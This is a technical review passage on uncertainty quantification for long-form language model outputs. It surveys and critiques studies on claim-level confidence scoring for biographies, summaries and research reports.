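Omissions could explain why these two scores moved in opposite directions. There are more true facts about a well-documented subject than fit in 140 words, so a claim that appears in only one sample may be one that the others left out. Entailment gives such a claim low confidence, while non-contradiction doesn't. For an obscure person, a claim that no other sample repeats is more likely to be invented. However, for four of the five models, the samples varied less on the science and geography texts than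 on the biographies, as measured by the number of distinct claims relative to the length of the original response.

Bouchard and colleagues suggest instead that the scores for individual claims were noisier on these texts and that averaging compounded the noise. The best claim-level AUROC did fall, from 0.73–0.80 on biographies to 0.67–0.72 on these texts. But this AUROC pools claims from different texts, so a narrower range would lower it too. Comparing claims only within the same text would help separate the two explanations. The subject matter is probably not the main cause, since claim-level results varied little between the four categories.

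### Calibration for little-known people

A confidence score can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated for little-known people. Suppose a method gives many claims a confidence of 0.70. Of these claims, 90% are about well-known people, and 73% of those claims are true. The other 10% are about little-known people, and 43% of those claims are true. Overall, 70% of the claims are true, but confidence is 27 percentage points too high for the little-known people.

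Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, looked for such differences in biographies that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B wrote of 8,541 people from a dataset of real Google queries. They formed 77 overlapping groups from attributes such as nationality, sex and the number of properties listed for a person in Wikidata, a public database, and measured the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

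One confidence score was the share of other sampled biographies that contained a given claim. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression, converted this score into a probability. On Llama's biographies, the squared calibration error was 0.00022 overall but 0.058 in the worst group. Their square roots give typical errors of about 1.5 and 24 percentage points.

The worst-scoring group was people from Europe or the Middle East with few Wikidata properties. For both models, the five groups that gained most from a group-aware correction also had few properties. Liu and Wu take this to mean that calibration is worst for people with little information online. Squared error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low, but too high seems more likely because models make more errors about these people. If so, agreement between samples falls for little-known people, but not by enough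 to reflect the higher error rate.

One way to correct this is to add group membership to the logistic regression:

log-odds of a true claim = λ₀ + λ₁ × score + Σ λ_g × (1 if the person belongs to group g, otherwise 0)

If a group's claims are true less often than their scores suggest, its λ_g is negative, which lowers the confidence of all its claims. This correction reduced the squared error in Llama's worst group from 0.058 to 0.006, leaving a typical gap of about 8 percentage points, and slightly reduced the overall error. It needs labelled claims and information about each person, which may be missing for the most obscure subjects.

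Liu and Wu found a similar problem with conformal prediction, which removes doubtful claims so that everything left in a biography is true with a chosen probability. One version met a 90% target overall but missed it for people with few Wikidata properties, by 5.6 percentage points in Llama's biographies and 6.6 points in Mistral's. Accounting for group membership reduced these errors to 1.7 and 1.2 points.

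### Invented people

An invented person is an extreme case of an obscure subject. In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026) asked four small open models for biographies of 77 people with made-up names. They created the names by recombining parts of real ones, changing a few letters ("Albert Einstan"), or borrowing the names of fictional characters. They sampled five responses per name and had another language model judge whether each contained hallucinations.

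The table gives AUROCs for two kinds of score. Whole-text entropy combines the probabilities of all the tokens. The claim-based score multiplies the token probabilities within each claim, subtracts each product from 1 and averages the results over claims. The mixed set adds 50 prompts about real people.

| Model | Whole-text entropy, invented | Claim-based, invented | Whole-text entropy, mixed | Claim-based, mixed |
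|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Responses tended to be either entirely right, for example by refusing, or entirely wrong, which should make this an easy test for a response-level score. But whole-text entropy did little better than guessing for Llama 3, so a mixture of true and false claims can't be the only reason such scores fail. The claim-based score may have helped by leaving out tokens that belong to no claim, though it made almost no difference for Mistral.

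Zhang, Yang and Zhou also propose their own method, which had the highest AUROC for three of the four models on the invented names. It classifies each response, partly by searching Wikidata for the person, then computes uncertainty differently for each class. Because it doesn't rely only on the model's behaviour, its advantage over the other scores may come largely from the search.

The made-up names are also an imperfect substitute for unknown people. About 58% of them are slight misspellings of real names, and a model that responds to "Albert Einstan" with a confident biography of Albert Einstein may have sensibly corrected a typo. Zhang, Yang and Zhou still consider a score good if it is high whenever the model writes a biography instead of refusing. All the scores they compared with their own use token probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether sampled biographies of an invented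 person would contradict one another.

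## The same fact asked alone and stated in a passage

Many of these problems come from the length of the text, so one possible remedy is to turn each claim in a passage into a short question. If a biography says that Ramesses IV came to the throne in 1149 BC, one can ask the model "When did Ramesses IV come to the throne?", sample a few answers and compute their semantic entropy. The answers are short, each makes one claim, and they all address the same question. Each claim in the passage then gets its own uncertainty score.

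The remedy assumes that a model's confidence in its answer to the isolated question is also its confidence in the claim it wrote. Suppose a model answers "1154 BC" with probability 0.9 and "1149 BC", which is false, with probability 0.1. The semantic entropy of the question is 0.33, whichever date the biography contains. If the biography contains the false date, by chance or because of something earlier in the text, that date gets the same fairly low uncertainty as the true one would. The remedy therefore works only if models write the same answer in a passage as they give to the isolated question, or if the method also compares the claim in the passage with the isolated answer.

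### How often the two formats agree

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, measured how often models get the same fact right in both short and long answers. Their benchmark, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from heavily viewed pages and half from little-viewed ones. Each topic has five factual questions, for 3,000 in total. A model answers each question alone in one sentence, and separately answers a long query that asks for all five facts. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers corrected the 77 faulty ones among 3,600. Another model graded the answers and agreed with a human annotator on 92% of the short ones and 95% of the long ones.

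The comparison covered 16 open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were more accurate when they answered each question separately than when they stated the same facts in a passage. For virtually every model, 73% to 78% of facts were either right in both formats or wrong in both. Two different wrong answers count as agreement. For example, if the right answer is "264 to 241 BCE", a model could answer "264 to 243 BCE" in one format and "264 to 241 AD" in the other, and the two would count as agreeing.

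Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude from the narrow range that this level of consistency is an intrinsic property of current models. But how much of that consistency could be chance depends on a model's accuracy. The paper also reports the share of facts right in both formats minus the share wrong in both, which runs from −0.01 to −0.51 across models. Adding 1 gives the sum of a model's accuracies in the two formats, so average accuracy ranges from about 50% to about 25%. Two unrelated sets of answers would agree on about 50% of facts at the higher accuracy and 63% at the lower, where most answers are wrong. Agreement of 75% is therefore well above chance for the stronger model but closer to chance for the weaker one.

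The experiment measured correctness and not uncertainty, but it allows a rough estimate of what the mismatch would cost an uncertainty score. Suppose a model is right about 45% of facts alone and 40% in the long answer, and the two formats agree on 75%:

| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 30% | 15% |
| Wrong alone | 10% | 45% |

A perfect confidence score for the isolated answers would give 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. Applied to the claims in the long answer, it would give 1 to three quarters of the true claims and one quarter of the false ones, for an AUROC of only 0.75. If it also gave 0 to any claim that differs from the isolated answer, it would correctly score the 15% of facts that are right alone but wrong in the long answer, and the AUROC would rise to 0.88. It would still give 0 to the true claims that the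 model gets wrong when asked alone.

### Position and momentum in SLAQ

Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests makes each fact harder to retrieve. If so, a score based on isolated questions would miss the decline, because each question asks for only one fact.

The later questions may also be harder in themselves. The model that wrote them was given the whole article and may have started with its central facts. The published curve covers only long answers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Plotting the accuracy of the isolated answers in the same order would show how much of the decline comes from the format.

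They also report what they call momentum. Accuracy rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four right answers in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as each success or error making another more likely. But the result is observational, and differences in topic difficulty could produce a similar pattern.

Suppose half of the topics are easy, with 60% accuracy on every fact, and half are hard, with 20%. Suppose also that no answer affects any other. After four right answers, the topic is almost certainly easy, so the next answer is right about 60% of the time. After three wrong answers, the topic is probably hard, and the next answer is right only 24% of the time. These figures are close to the measured ones, even though earlier answers have no effect on later ones in this example.

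The example ignores position, however. Only the fifth fact can follow four right answers, and average accuracy there is 30%, so topics would have to differ more than the example assumes to explain the 57%. They may well differ that much, since SLAQ deliberately combines popular and obscure topics. A better test of whether one error causes the next would be to change an earlier answer and have the model continue, as Zhao and colleagues did with biographies.

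Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also tested four small Qwen models on 240 facts, half answered correctly in both formats and half in only one. For each answer, they switched off parts of the network one at a time to find the ones that mattered most. The most important parts for the short and long answers overlapped slightly more when both answers were right. The number of shared parts divided by the total was 0.32 when both were right and 0.27 when only one was. A classifier that combined six similarity measures told the two groups apart with 76% to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

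This suggests that a model may process the same fact differently in the two formats. The method doesn't provide a usable uncertainty score, because it measures the effect on the correct answer's tokens and so requires knowing the answer.

### Expressed doubt in the two formats

SLAQ tested only small models, but *UNCLE* found a similar gap in larger ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its long questions list the details to cover, such as a film's director and running time, and each detail also has its own short question. The benchmark counts a detail as known to a model if at least one of five sampled short answers is right. The ten models correctly stated 86% to 97% of the details they knew when asked about each one alone, and 79% to 96% in long answers. Every model did worse in long answers, by 1 to 11 percentage points. The definition of a known detail favours the short format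 somewhat, since it relies on short questions.

The models were prompted to say when they were unsure, but they rarely did. No model expressed uncertainty about more than 6% of the details it didn't know, in either format. All ten expressed uncertainty more often in short answers than in long ones. The published rates imply that GPT-4 expressed uncertainty about roughly 10% of details in short answers and 7% in long ones, and GPT-3.5 about roughly 5% and 2%.

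The additional doubt in short answers was often misplaced. For GPT-3.5, only 3% of the details it marked as uncertain in short answers were unknown to it, compared with 32% in long answers. The percentage was also lower in short answers for eight of the other nine models. However, a detail counts as known even if four of the five sampled answers were wrong, and doubt about such a detail is reasonable.

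*UNCLE* also compares the formats detail by detail, and reports that details labelled U-C are often more common than those labelled C-U, the reverse category. But it defines U-C in two opposite ways. A chart caption defines it as uncertain in the short answer and certain in the long one, while the definition in the text is the reverse. The caption is probably right, because models generally expressed more uncertainty in short answers.

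The chart's percentages also conflict with the main results. According to the chart, Llama 3 expressed uncertainty about 40% of details in both formats after training on short answers. The results table implies totals of about 24% in short answers and 11% in long ones, so the chart and table can't both be right if they describe the same data. The evidence that a gap exists between formats is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

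### Turning a biography into questions

Farquhar and colleagues developed the best-known version of the remedy. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other detailed coverage. A language model split the biographies into 150 claims, and the researchers labelled 45 of them false by hand. They scored each claim in four steps:

1. A language model writes six questions that the claim could answer. The prompt asks for varied questions and forbids yes-or-no ones.
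2. GPT-4 gives three new, very short answers to each question.
3. An entailment model groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning, and the semantic entropy of the groups is the question's uncertainty.
4. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty.

This test uses a looser grouping rule. Two answers match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. If more than half of the answers to a question say that the information is unknown or unavailable, the question gets the maximum uncertainty.

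GPT-4's prompt for each question includes the biography up to that point and asks for a next sentence that answers the question. This helps when a question depends on context, such as which film the text is discussing. But an earlier error can also influence the new answers. If a biography has already called the racing-car designer Rory Byrne an architect, the prompt for a question about his awards contains that mistake.

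Adding the original claim to the answers connects the score to what the biography says, but only loosely, because entropy measures how divided the answers are and not which group the claim is in. If all three new answers give 1154 BC and the biography gives 1149 BC, the groups have three members and one, and the entropy is 0.56. If two of the new answers agree with the biography and one doesn't, the groups are again three and one, and the entropy is the same. If only one agrees and the other two give 1154 BC, the entropy rises to 0.69, although the claim has more support than when all three answers contradicted it.

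The method still had a higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true or using an adapted version of P(True). P(True) did slightly better only after the least certain 20% of claims were removed. But the test had only 45 false and 105 true claims, so an AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of error of 0.08 to 0.09 either way, even if the claims were independent. Farquhar and colleagues say that writing the questions was the main source of errors, because the questions sometimes missed obvious aspects of a claim.

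### Three ways to score a claim

Bakman and colleagues tested the idea with 19 uncertainty methods. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini each wrote 50 biographies and 50 texts on other subjects from LongFact, which yielded 1,049 to 1,780 claims per model and dataset. SAFE, the grader that uses Google searches, labelled the claims. The researchers compared three ways of giving a short-answer method the question and answer it needs.

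| Strategy | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The original request, such as "Tell me a bio of Ji Sung" | The claim |
| Question generation | A new question written for the claim | The claim |
| Question and answer generation | A new question written for the claim | A new answer from the model, if it agrees with the claim |

The last strategy gives a claim very high uncertainty if the new answer doesn't agree with it. This strategy generally worked best, and the naive one worked worst.

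The example of Ramesses IV suggests that some of the advantage of generating a new answer may come from comparing it with the claim, rather than from a better estimate of uncertainty. Semantic entropy depends only on the question and the sampled answers, so under question generation the claim scores 0.33 whether the date in it is 1154 BC or 1149 BC. When a new answer is generated, the model answers 1154 BC nine times out of ten, and the false claim of 1149 BC then gets very high uncertainty. Bakman and colleagues give a different reason for generating a new answer, that it comes from the model's own distribution of answers to the question.

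Using five questions per claim instead of one improved nearly all the results. Averaging the five scores worked better than taking the lowest or highest.

Even so, PRR was clearly lower than on TriviaQA, where the best single method reached 0.78 for Llama and 0.77 for GPT-4o-mini. It was lower on LongFact than on biographies. Part of the drop may have causes other than the format. TriviaQA supplies reference answers, whereas SAFE has to search for evidence and sometimes misjudges a claim. Some claims also don't lead to good questions.

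### Claims without a good question

Bouchard and colleagues report the weakest results for question-based scoring. For each of their five models, the question-based score that worked best on single claims had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies and about 0.56 to 0.59 on scientific and geographical texts. Claim-response entailment, which checks whether other sampled texts support the claim, reached 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the other texts. Asking the model for its confidence in a claim also worked better than question-based scoring.

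They blame the size of the claims. Katherine Ryan, their earlier example, has five professions, so a question about her profession has five correct answers. If a model knows all five and names one at random, two of its answers match only 20% of the time. If it always gives the same wrong profession for someone else, its answers would always match. The true claim that Ryan was an actor would therefore look much less certain than the false one.

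"Who worked as an actor?" is no better, because it has thousands of correct answers. A yes-or-no question has only one correct answer, but it reveals the claim. Bouchard and colleagues say this makes verification meaningless. That seems too strong, because P(True) also shows the model a proposed answer and can still be informative. But the remedy is meant to test whether the model would produce the claim independently, and a yes-or-no question tests only whether the model accepts it.

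The examples in Bakman and colleagues' question-writing prompt have the same problem. One takes the claim that Abraham Lincoln is best known for leading the country through the Civil War and asks for his "most significant historical contribution". A model could reasonably answer that he ended slavery. Another asks whether stock market speculation contributed to the Great Depression, which restates the whole claim.

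A question about someone's date or place of birth, by contrast, normally has one correct answer. If badly posed questions are the main cause of the poor results, question-based scores should do much better on dates and places than on professions and achievements. Testing the two kinds of claim separately would show whether they do.

Larger claims may also help. Farquhar and colleagues' biographies averaged 442 characters and about 7 claims, while the slightly longer ones in Bouchard and colleagues' study averaged more than 20. Each of Farquhar and colleagues' claims therefore contained more information, which may have made it easier to write a question with one answer. Bouchard and colleagues mention this difference when they note that the earlier study had better results. They also used only one question per claim, while Farquhar and colleagues used six.

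The methods also differ in whether they compare the new answers with the original claim, which could matter just as much. In Bouchard and colleagues' question-based scores, the claim determines the question, but the new answers are compared only with one another. If a biography wrongly gives 1149 BC and the model answers "1154 BC" every time, the false claim gets the highest possible confidence. Farquhar and colleagues include the claim in the comparison, and Bakman and colleagues' best strategy requires the new answer to match it.

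Results from Fan and colleagues suggest that it is useful to compare a passage's claims with answers to the same questions asked alone. The entropy of the isolated answers had a lower AUROC than support from other sampled texts for all six models, on both biographies and LongFact. But adding a check for contradictions between the isolated answers and the claims raised the average AUROC of that support from 0.72 to 0.74 on LongFact, and by more on biographies.

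Asking about a fact on its own therefore seems more useful as an addition to other evidence than as a replacement for it. It can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show up in sampled passages, as it did for Byrne's profession.

Averaging over a whole text also reduces the disadvantage of question-based scores, perhaps because errors on single claims partly cancel out. On GPT-4o's biographies, the best question-based score for claims correlated at 0.52 with factual precision, compared with 0.56 for claim-response entailment. On the scientific and geographical texts, a question-based score was among the strongest claim-based predictors of precision.

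For a text with 25 claims, Bouchard and colleagues' method needs 176 additional language model outputs if it asks one question per claim and collects six answers to each question. Claim-response entailment with ten sampled texts needs only 11.

### Thresholds tuned on other questions

A system that flags doubtful claims also needs a threshold, and one chosen on short questions may not suit claims from long text. Bakman and colleagues tested how well thresholds transfer between datasets. They used a tuning set of 500 questions to choose each threshold so that it caught a target share of a model's wrong answers. This share is called the recall. They then applied the threshold to 1,000 test questions and measured the gap between the target and actual recall. The average recall error is the average size of this gap over all targets from 0 to 1.

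The table gives the error for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA after tuning on three datasets. Natural Questions is another set of short factual questions, and GSM8K contains arithmetic problems.

| Score | Tuned on TriviaQA | Tuned on Natural Questions | Tuned on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
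| Eccentricity | 0.040 | 0.037 | 0.069 |
| Degree score | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Most scores were close to their targets when the tuning and test questions came from the same dataset. A system that uses P(True) tuned on arithmetic and is meant to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only about 55%, if it falls short by the average error. Across both models and all the combinations tested, only MARS, semantic entropy and eccentricity missed their targets by less than 0.10.

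Tuning on a different dataset doesn't always increase the error. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy for GPT-4o-mini had an error of 0.060 when tuned on TriviaQA and 0.029 when tuned on Natural Questions. GPT-4o-mini may have made too few mistakes on the TriviaQA tuning questions for the threshold to be set precisely.

None of these tests applied a threshold set on short answers to claims in long text, but the same problem could easily occur there. Suppose the uncertainty scores of wrong short answers follow a normal curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.16 catches 80% of them. If every score is 0.5 lower in long text, for right and wrong claims alike, the same threshold catches only 63% of the wrong ones, even though AUROC and PRR stay the same.

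Bakman and colleagues recommend tuning on data similar to what the system will handle in use, which here means labelled claims from long texts. At the 4 dollars per biography that Min and colleagues paid, labelling 500 claims would cost roughly 50 to 80 dollars. Claims from the same biography tend to be right or wrong together, so setting a reliable threshold would probably take more claims than separate questions.

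## How far the findings hold for summaries and reports

Most of the evidence on these causes comes from biographies that a model wrote from memory and a grader checked against Wikipedia. Summaries and reports also contain many claims, so a single score for the whole text can't show where an error is, and averaging over hundreds of tokens dilutes the effect of an error on the score. Causes that involve recall are less likely to apply when a model summarizes a document, because it can read the facts it needs.

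### What a visible source changes

In a summary, an error is a statement that the source doesn't support. Suppose an article says that Ramesses IV came to the throne in 1154 BC and died in 1149 BC. A model that might confuse the two dates when writing from memory can copy the right one with a probability close to 1, so an obscure pharaoh should be almost as easy to summarize as a famous one. If the article has the wrong date, correcting it in the summary counts as an error, but repeating it doesn't.

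Copying makes token probabilities harder to interpret. Models tend to give high probability to text that repeats the source, so a low probability often marks a place where the summary departs from the source's wording. That departure may be an invention or a good paraphrase. The model can also copy the wrong detail. If the summary wrongly says that Ramesses IV came to the throne in 1149 BC, the model may give that date a much higher probability than one that appears nowhere in the source, because 1149 BC is in the article.

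Methods that measure agreement between samples have a different problem, because two good summaries can select different content. If an article contains 20 equally important facts and each summary includes five chosen at random, there are 15,504 possible selections, and two summaries share 1.25 facts on average. Nearly every sample would form its own meaning group, even if all were faithful.

Scoring each claim by its support from other samples doesn't fully solve this, because support then depends on the claim's importance as well as its reliability. Suppose a model mentions an article's main event in 90% of its summaries but misreports it in a third of those. The false version appears in 30% of the samples, so it gets more support than a true minor detail that appears in 10%. In their LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues argue that sampling methods can't score individual claims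 at all, because sampled texts may diverge too much and miss some claims. The results for claim-response entailment on biographies show that this is too strong, but the problem is probably more serious for summaries.

### Uncertainty scores on short summaries

Most tests of uncertainty scores on summaries use very short ones, such as the one-sentence summaries in XSum. They therefore show how the scores perform when the task changes from answering questions to summarizing, but provide little evidence about how the scores perform on longer text.

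*Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) compared the two tasks for three open models. It graded summaries with AlignScore, a model that rates how well a text agrees with its source. The table gives the PRR on question answering, averaged over four datasets, and then the PRR on XSum. The models always chose the most probable next token. The PRR covers only rejecting up to half of the outputs.

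| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36 → 0.03 | 0.42 → 0.01 | 0.44 → 0.16 |
| Degree score | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.42 → 0.14 | 0.48 → 0.20 |
| Perplexity | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.20 | 0.46 → 0.16 |
| Sequence probability | 0.41 → 0.33 | 0.48 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.20 |

Semantic entropy became almost useless for Llama and Mistral, even though a one-sentence summary has room for only a few claims, possibly because the sampled summaries selected different content from the article. Token probabilities remained more useful for those two models, perhaps because copying raises both a summary's probability and its AlignScore. If so, the scores partly detect copying. This is useful for avoiding invented facts, but a sentence copied from an unimportant part of an article makes a poor summary.

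The same paper's method, CoCoA, multiplies a token-probability score by the average dissimilarity between the output and the sampled outputs. This raised the PRR on summaries by 0.02 to 0.11 in all nine combinations of model and token score. Using the average dissimilarity between all pairs of samples worked less well, which makes sense if some articles allow more varied summaries than others. The overall spread would then depend partly on the article, while the distance of one summary from the rest would be more informative about that summary.

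In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), disagreement among a model's own samples had a correlation of +0.16 with the quality of XSum summaries, as measured by ROUGE. More uncertain summaries therefore scored slightly better, when they should have scored worse. Disagreement between different models had a correlation of −0.21, which is in the right direction but still weak.

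Some sampling methods do better. Nguyen and colleagues averaged results over two summarization and two translation datasets. Among the scores that need no token probabilities, lexical similarity, which did poorly on questions, ranked second to their own method. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.807 for a modified semantic entropy on SamSum, a set of short dialogues with summaries. That is about as high as ordinary semantic entropy scores on trivia questions, but the figure depends on the cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable summaries.

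### Rankings that change with the quality measure

A summary can be faithful but omit the main point, or cover the main point in clumsy prose. In *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of quality measure matters. They computed 14 uncertainty scores for summaries by Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and the older, smaller BART, and graded the summaries with 31 automatic measures.

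The table shows some of their PRRs for Llama 2 on AESLC, a set of emails whose reference summaries are their subject lines. ROUGE-L compares the output with the reference, and SummaC checks the output for content the email doesn't support. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the model's internal representation of an example is from those of training examples.

| Score | ROUGE-L | SummaC | Average over all 31 measures |
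|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Sequence probability | 0.21 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| P(True) | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.13 |

P(True) is the worst of these scores under ROUGE-L and the best under SummaC. Sequence probability does fairly well under ROUGE-L but worse than random under SummaC. The SummaC result fits poorly with the idea that probable summaries are faithful because they copy the source, although a subject line has little room for whole copied sentences.

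The PRR of sequence probability varies even among measures of the same property, from −0.25 to 0.14 across the seven other measures that also rate consistency. When GPT-3.5 was the judge, the PRR was 0.10 if the model was given the original email and −0.25 if it was given the reference subject line instead.

Against human annotations of 100 dialogue summaries, the uncertainty scores still often failed to reach a positive PRR, and some ranked differently than they did under automatic measures. The experiments used older models, and He and colleagues ran each one only once. Still, a PRR on summaries means little unless readers know which quality measure it uses. This problem is milder for biographies because most studies grade them by factual precision.

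Length adds a further complication, because perplexity falls too steeply with length on XSum, as Vashurin and colleagues found in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*.

### Errors at the end of long summaries

The best evidence on longer summaries concerns where errors occur. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize Wikipedia articles of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The models' long summaries ranged from 200–250 words for the shortest articles to 1,600–2,000 words for the longest.

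They split each summary sentence into claims and used an entailment model to estimate the probability that each source sentence implied each claim. A claim's faithfulness score was the highest of these probabilities. They then divided each summary into five equal parts. The table averages their results for two of the models over the eight article lengths.

| Part of the summary | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
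|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Second fifth | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Third fifth | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Last fifth | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Llama's faithfulness fell throughout the summary, with the largest drop at the end. Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also tended to be least faithful near the end, but Mistral did not. Llama showed the same pattern on scientific papers from arXiv and PubMed and on government reports. Even in summaries of 100 to 200 words, faithfulness declined towards the end for every model except Mistral.

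The scoring method may exaggerate the drop. It compares a claim with one source sentence at a time, so a claim that correctly combines two sentences can get a low score. If summaries tend to end with general conclusions, their last parts would look less faithful than they are. Mistral's results suggest the scoring method isn't the whole explanation, unless its summaries end differently.

Yang and colleagues considered whether all summaries become less faithful as they reach less important material. On news articles, the faithfulness of human-written summaries dipped in the middle but recovered, while that of Llama's summaries fell below 0.6 at the end. They also found that Llama gave the last sentence of its summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, whereas Mistral treated the three about equally. They suggest that models rely more on their own text, and less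 on the source, as a summary grows. The evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish the cause.

Running out of well-known facts is probably the main cause in biographies, but it is a poor explanation for summaries because the source still contains plenty of material. For articles of 7,000 tokens, summarizing separate chunks and merging the results raised the faithfulness of the last fifth of the summary from 0.64 to 0.75. This fits the attention explanation, but the improvement could also come from giving the model less to read at a time.

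None of these experiments measured uncertainty. If a model relies increasingly on its own text, its later errors may fit that text well and have high token probabilities. Sampling other responses could reveal these errors, but only if those responses cover the same points.

### Research reports

A research report can run to thousands of words and draw conclusions that none of its sources state. A claim may misrepresent its source or repeat a mistake in it, and a conclusion may not follow even if every cited fact is right.

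Problems of form should become severe at this length. If agreement between two sampled reports on each of 200 claims were independent and had probability 0.99, the reports would agree on all 200 only 13% of the time. In a report of 10,000 tokens, the wrong date from the earlier example would shift the mean log-probability by 0.0008, compared with 0.028 in a 300-token biography.

Even work on systems that write such reports lacks direct measurements. In *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026) built a system that plans a report, divides it into smaller questions, searches the web for answers and attaches a confidence value to each step of the search. They measured calibration only on a question-answering benchmark, where their system's normalized calibration error was 0.34 and the next best model's was 0.36. They call calibration largely infeasible for the reports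 themselves because no definitive reference answers exist.

Yuan and colleagues graded finished reports on 100 research tasks for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction-following. These grades don't show whether confident claims are true more often than doubtful ones. From case studies, they also report that confidence was higher for quantitative and scientific claims than for philosophical or policy ones. That difference is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the confidence levels match how often the claims are true.

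Their confidence value reflects how well the evidence gathered so far supports the current conclusion, not the probability that the conclusion is right. In one example, the system researched the investment principles of the businessman Duan Yongping, and its confidence rose from 3 to 8 after it read a single sentence listing them. A clear but mistaken page could have the same effect. The system also writes the introduction and conclusion after the research, so their claims may combine several answers rather than answer any one question.

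Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, also study "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly before they answer, but test them only on eight sets of short questions. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B to search and answer, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model's average accuracy rose from 14% to 37%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.58 to 0.55, and its calibration error was still 0.52.

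The average log-probability of the trained model's answers had an AUROC of only 0.51. The answers were short, so length can't explain this. The model may have copied answers from the pages it retrieved, which would make them probable whether or not they were right. If so, retrieval could also make token probabilities less useful for detecting errors in reports.

Xu and colleagues improved stated confidence by rewarding the model in proportion to its confidence when it was right and penalizing it in the same way when it was wrong. They applied this to the confidence it stated after its last search and again after its answer. The AUROC rose to 0.71 and the calibration error fell to 0.18. Training requires a correct answer to compare with, and few claims in a research report have one.

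The closest evidence for report-length output comes from fiction. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to find passages that contradicted earlier ones. In two Qwen3 models, average token entropy was 12% and 19% higher in the contradictory passages than in the text as a whole. Token scores can therefore give some information about where errors are, even in very long texts. But the comparison doesn't show how well entropy separates false passages from true ones, and contradictions may often involve names and numbers, which are hard to predict even when they are correct.

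For most of the error types examined in detail, the contradictions appeared on average between 34% and 49% of the way through a story, rather than clustering at the end. Stories have no external source to misreport, so we can infer little from this about where a report would misstate its evidence.

The study by Li and colleagues shows how hard it is to label long texts. They planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. Two professional novelists found 17% of them, and the automatic checker found 55%. Anyone who tests uncertainty scores on reports would face a similar problem and would also have to check outside sources.

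### Models that reason before they write

Many models that now write reports reason at length first, which may make their final text harder to score. On SALT, the benchmark of long answers that a program can check exactly, Amit and colleagues compared models that differed only in whether training or a prompt made them reason. Reasoning raised precision, the share of generated items that were right, by 78% in relative terms, but lowered AUROC by 23% in relative terms. For example, a model with a precision of 0.40 and an AUROC of 0.75 would move to about 0.71 and 0.58.

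Training models to reason had a larger effect in both directions than prompting them to reason. Calibration error fell by 61%, but the higher precision statistically accounted for this drop. Reasoning improved the answers but did not make confidence better at separating right items from wrong ones.

Copying may again be part of the reason. Amit and colleagues scored only the final answer. If a model generates a number while reasoning and then copies it into the answer, the number will have a high probability in the answer even if its probability was low when the model first generated it. Easy errors may also disappear first, leaving ones that are harder to detect. The experiment does not directly support either explanation.

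SALT's tasks have exact answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reports. A report's author has to choose and combine material, which leaves more uncertainty in the final text. SALT doesn't test agreement between samples, which could still reveal a number that changes each time the model reasons.

### Coverage by type of text

In the table, "measured" means an experiment on that type of text found the effect. "Inferred" means the effect follows from how the scores work or from results on other text. "Untested" means these studies neither found the effect nor give a firm reason to expect it. The last column covers only research reports. Clinical reports draw on one patient's records and often follow a fixed format, so they need separate evidence.

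| Cause | Biographies | Summaries | Research reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for true and false claims | Measured | Inferred | Inferred |
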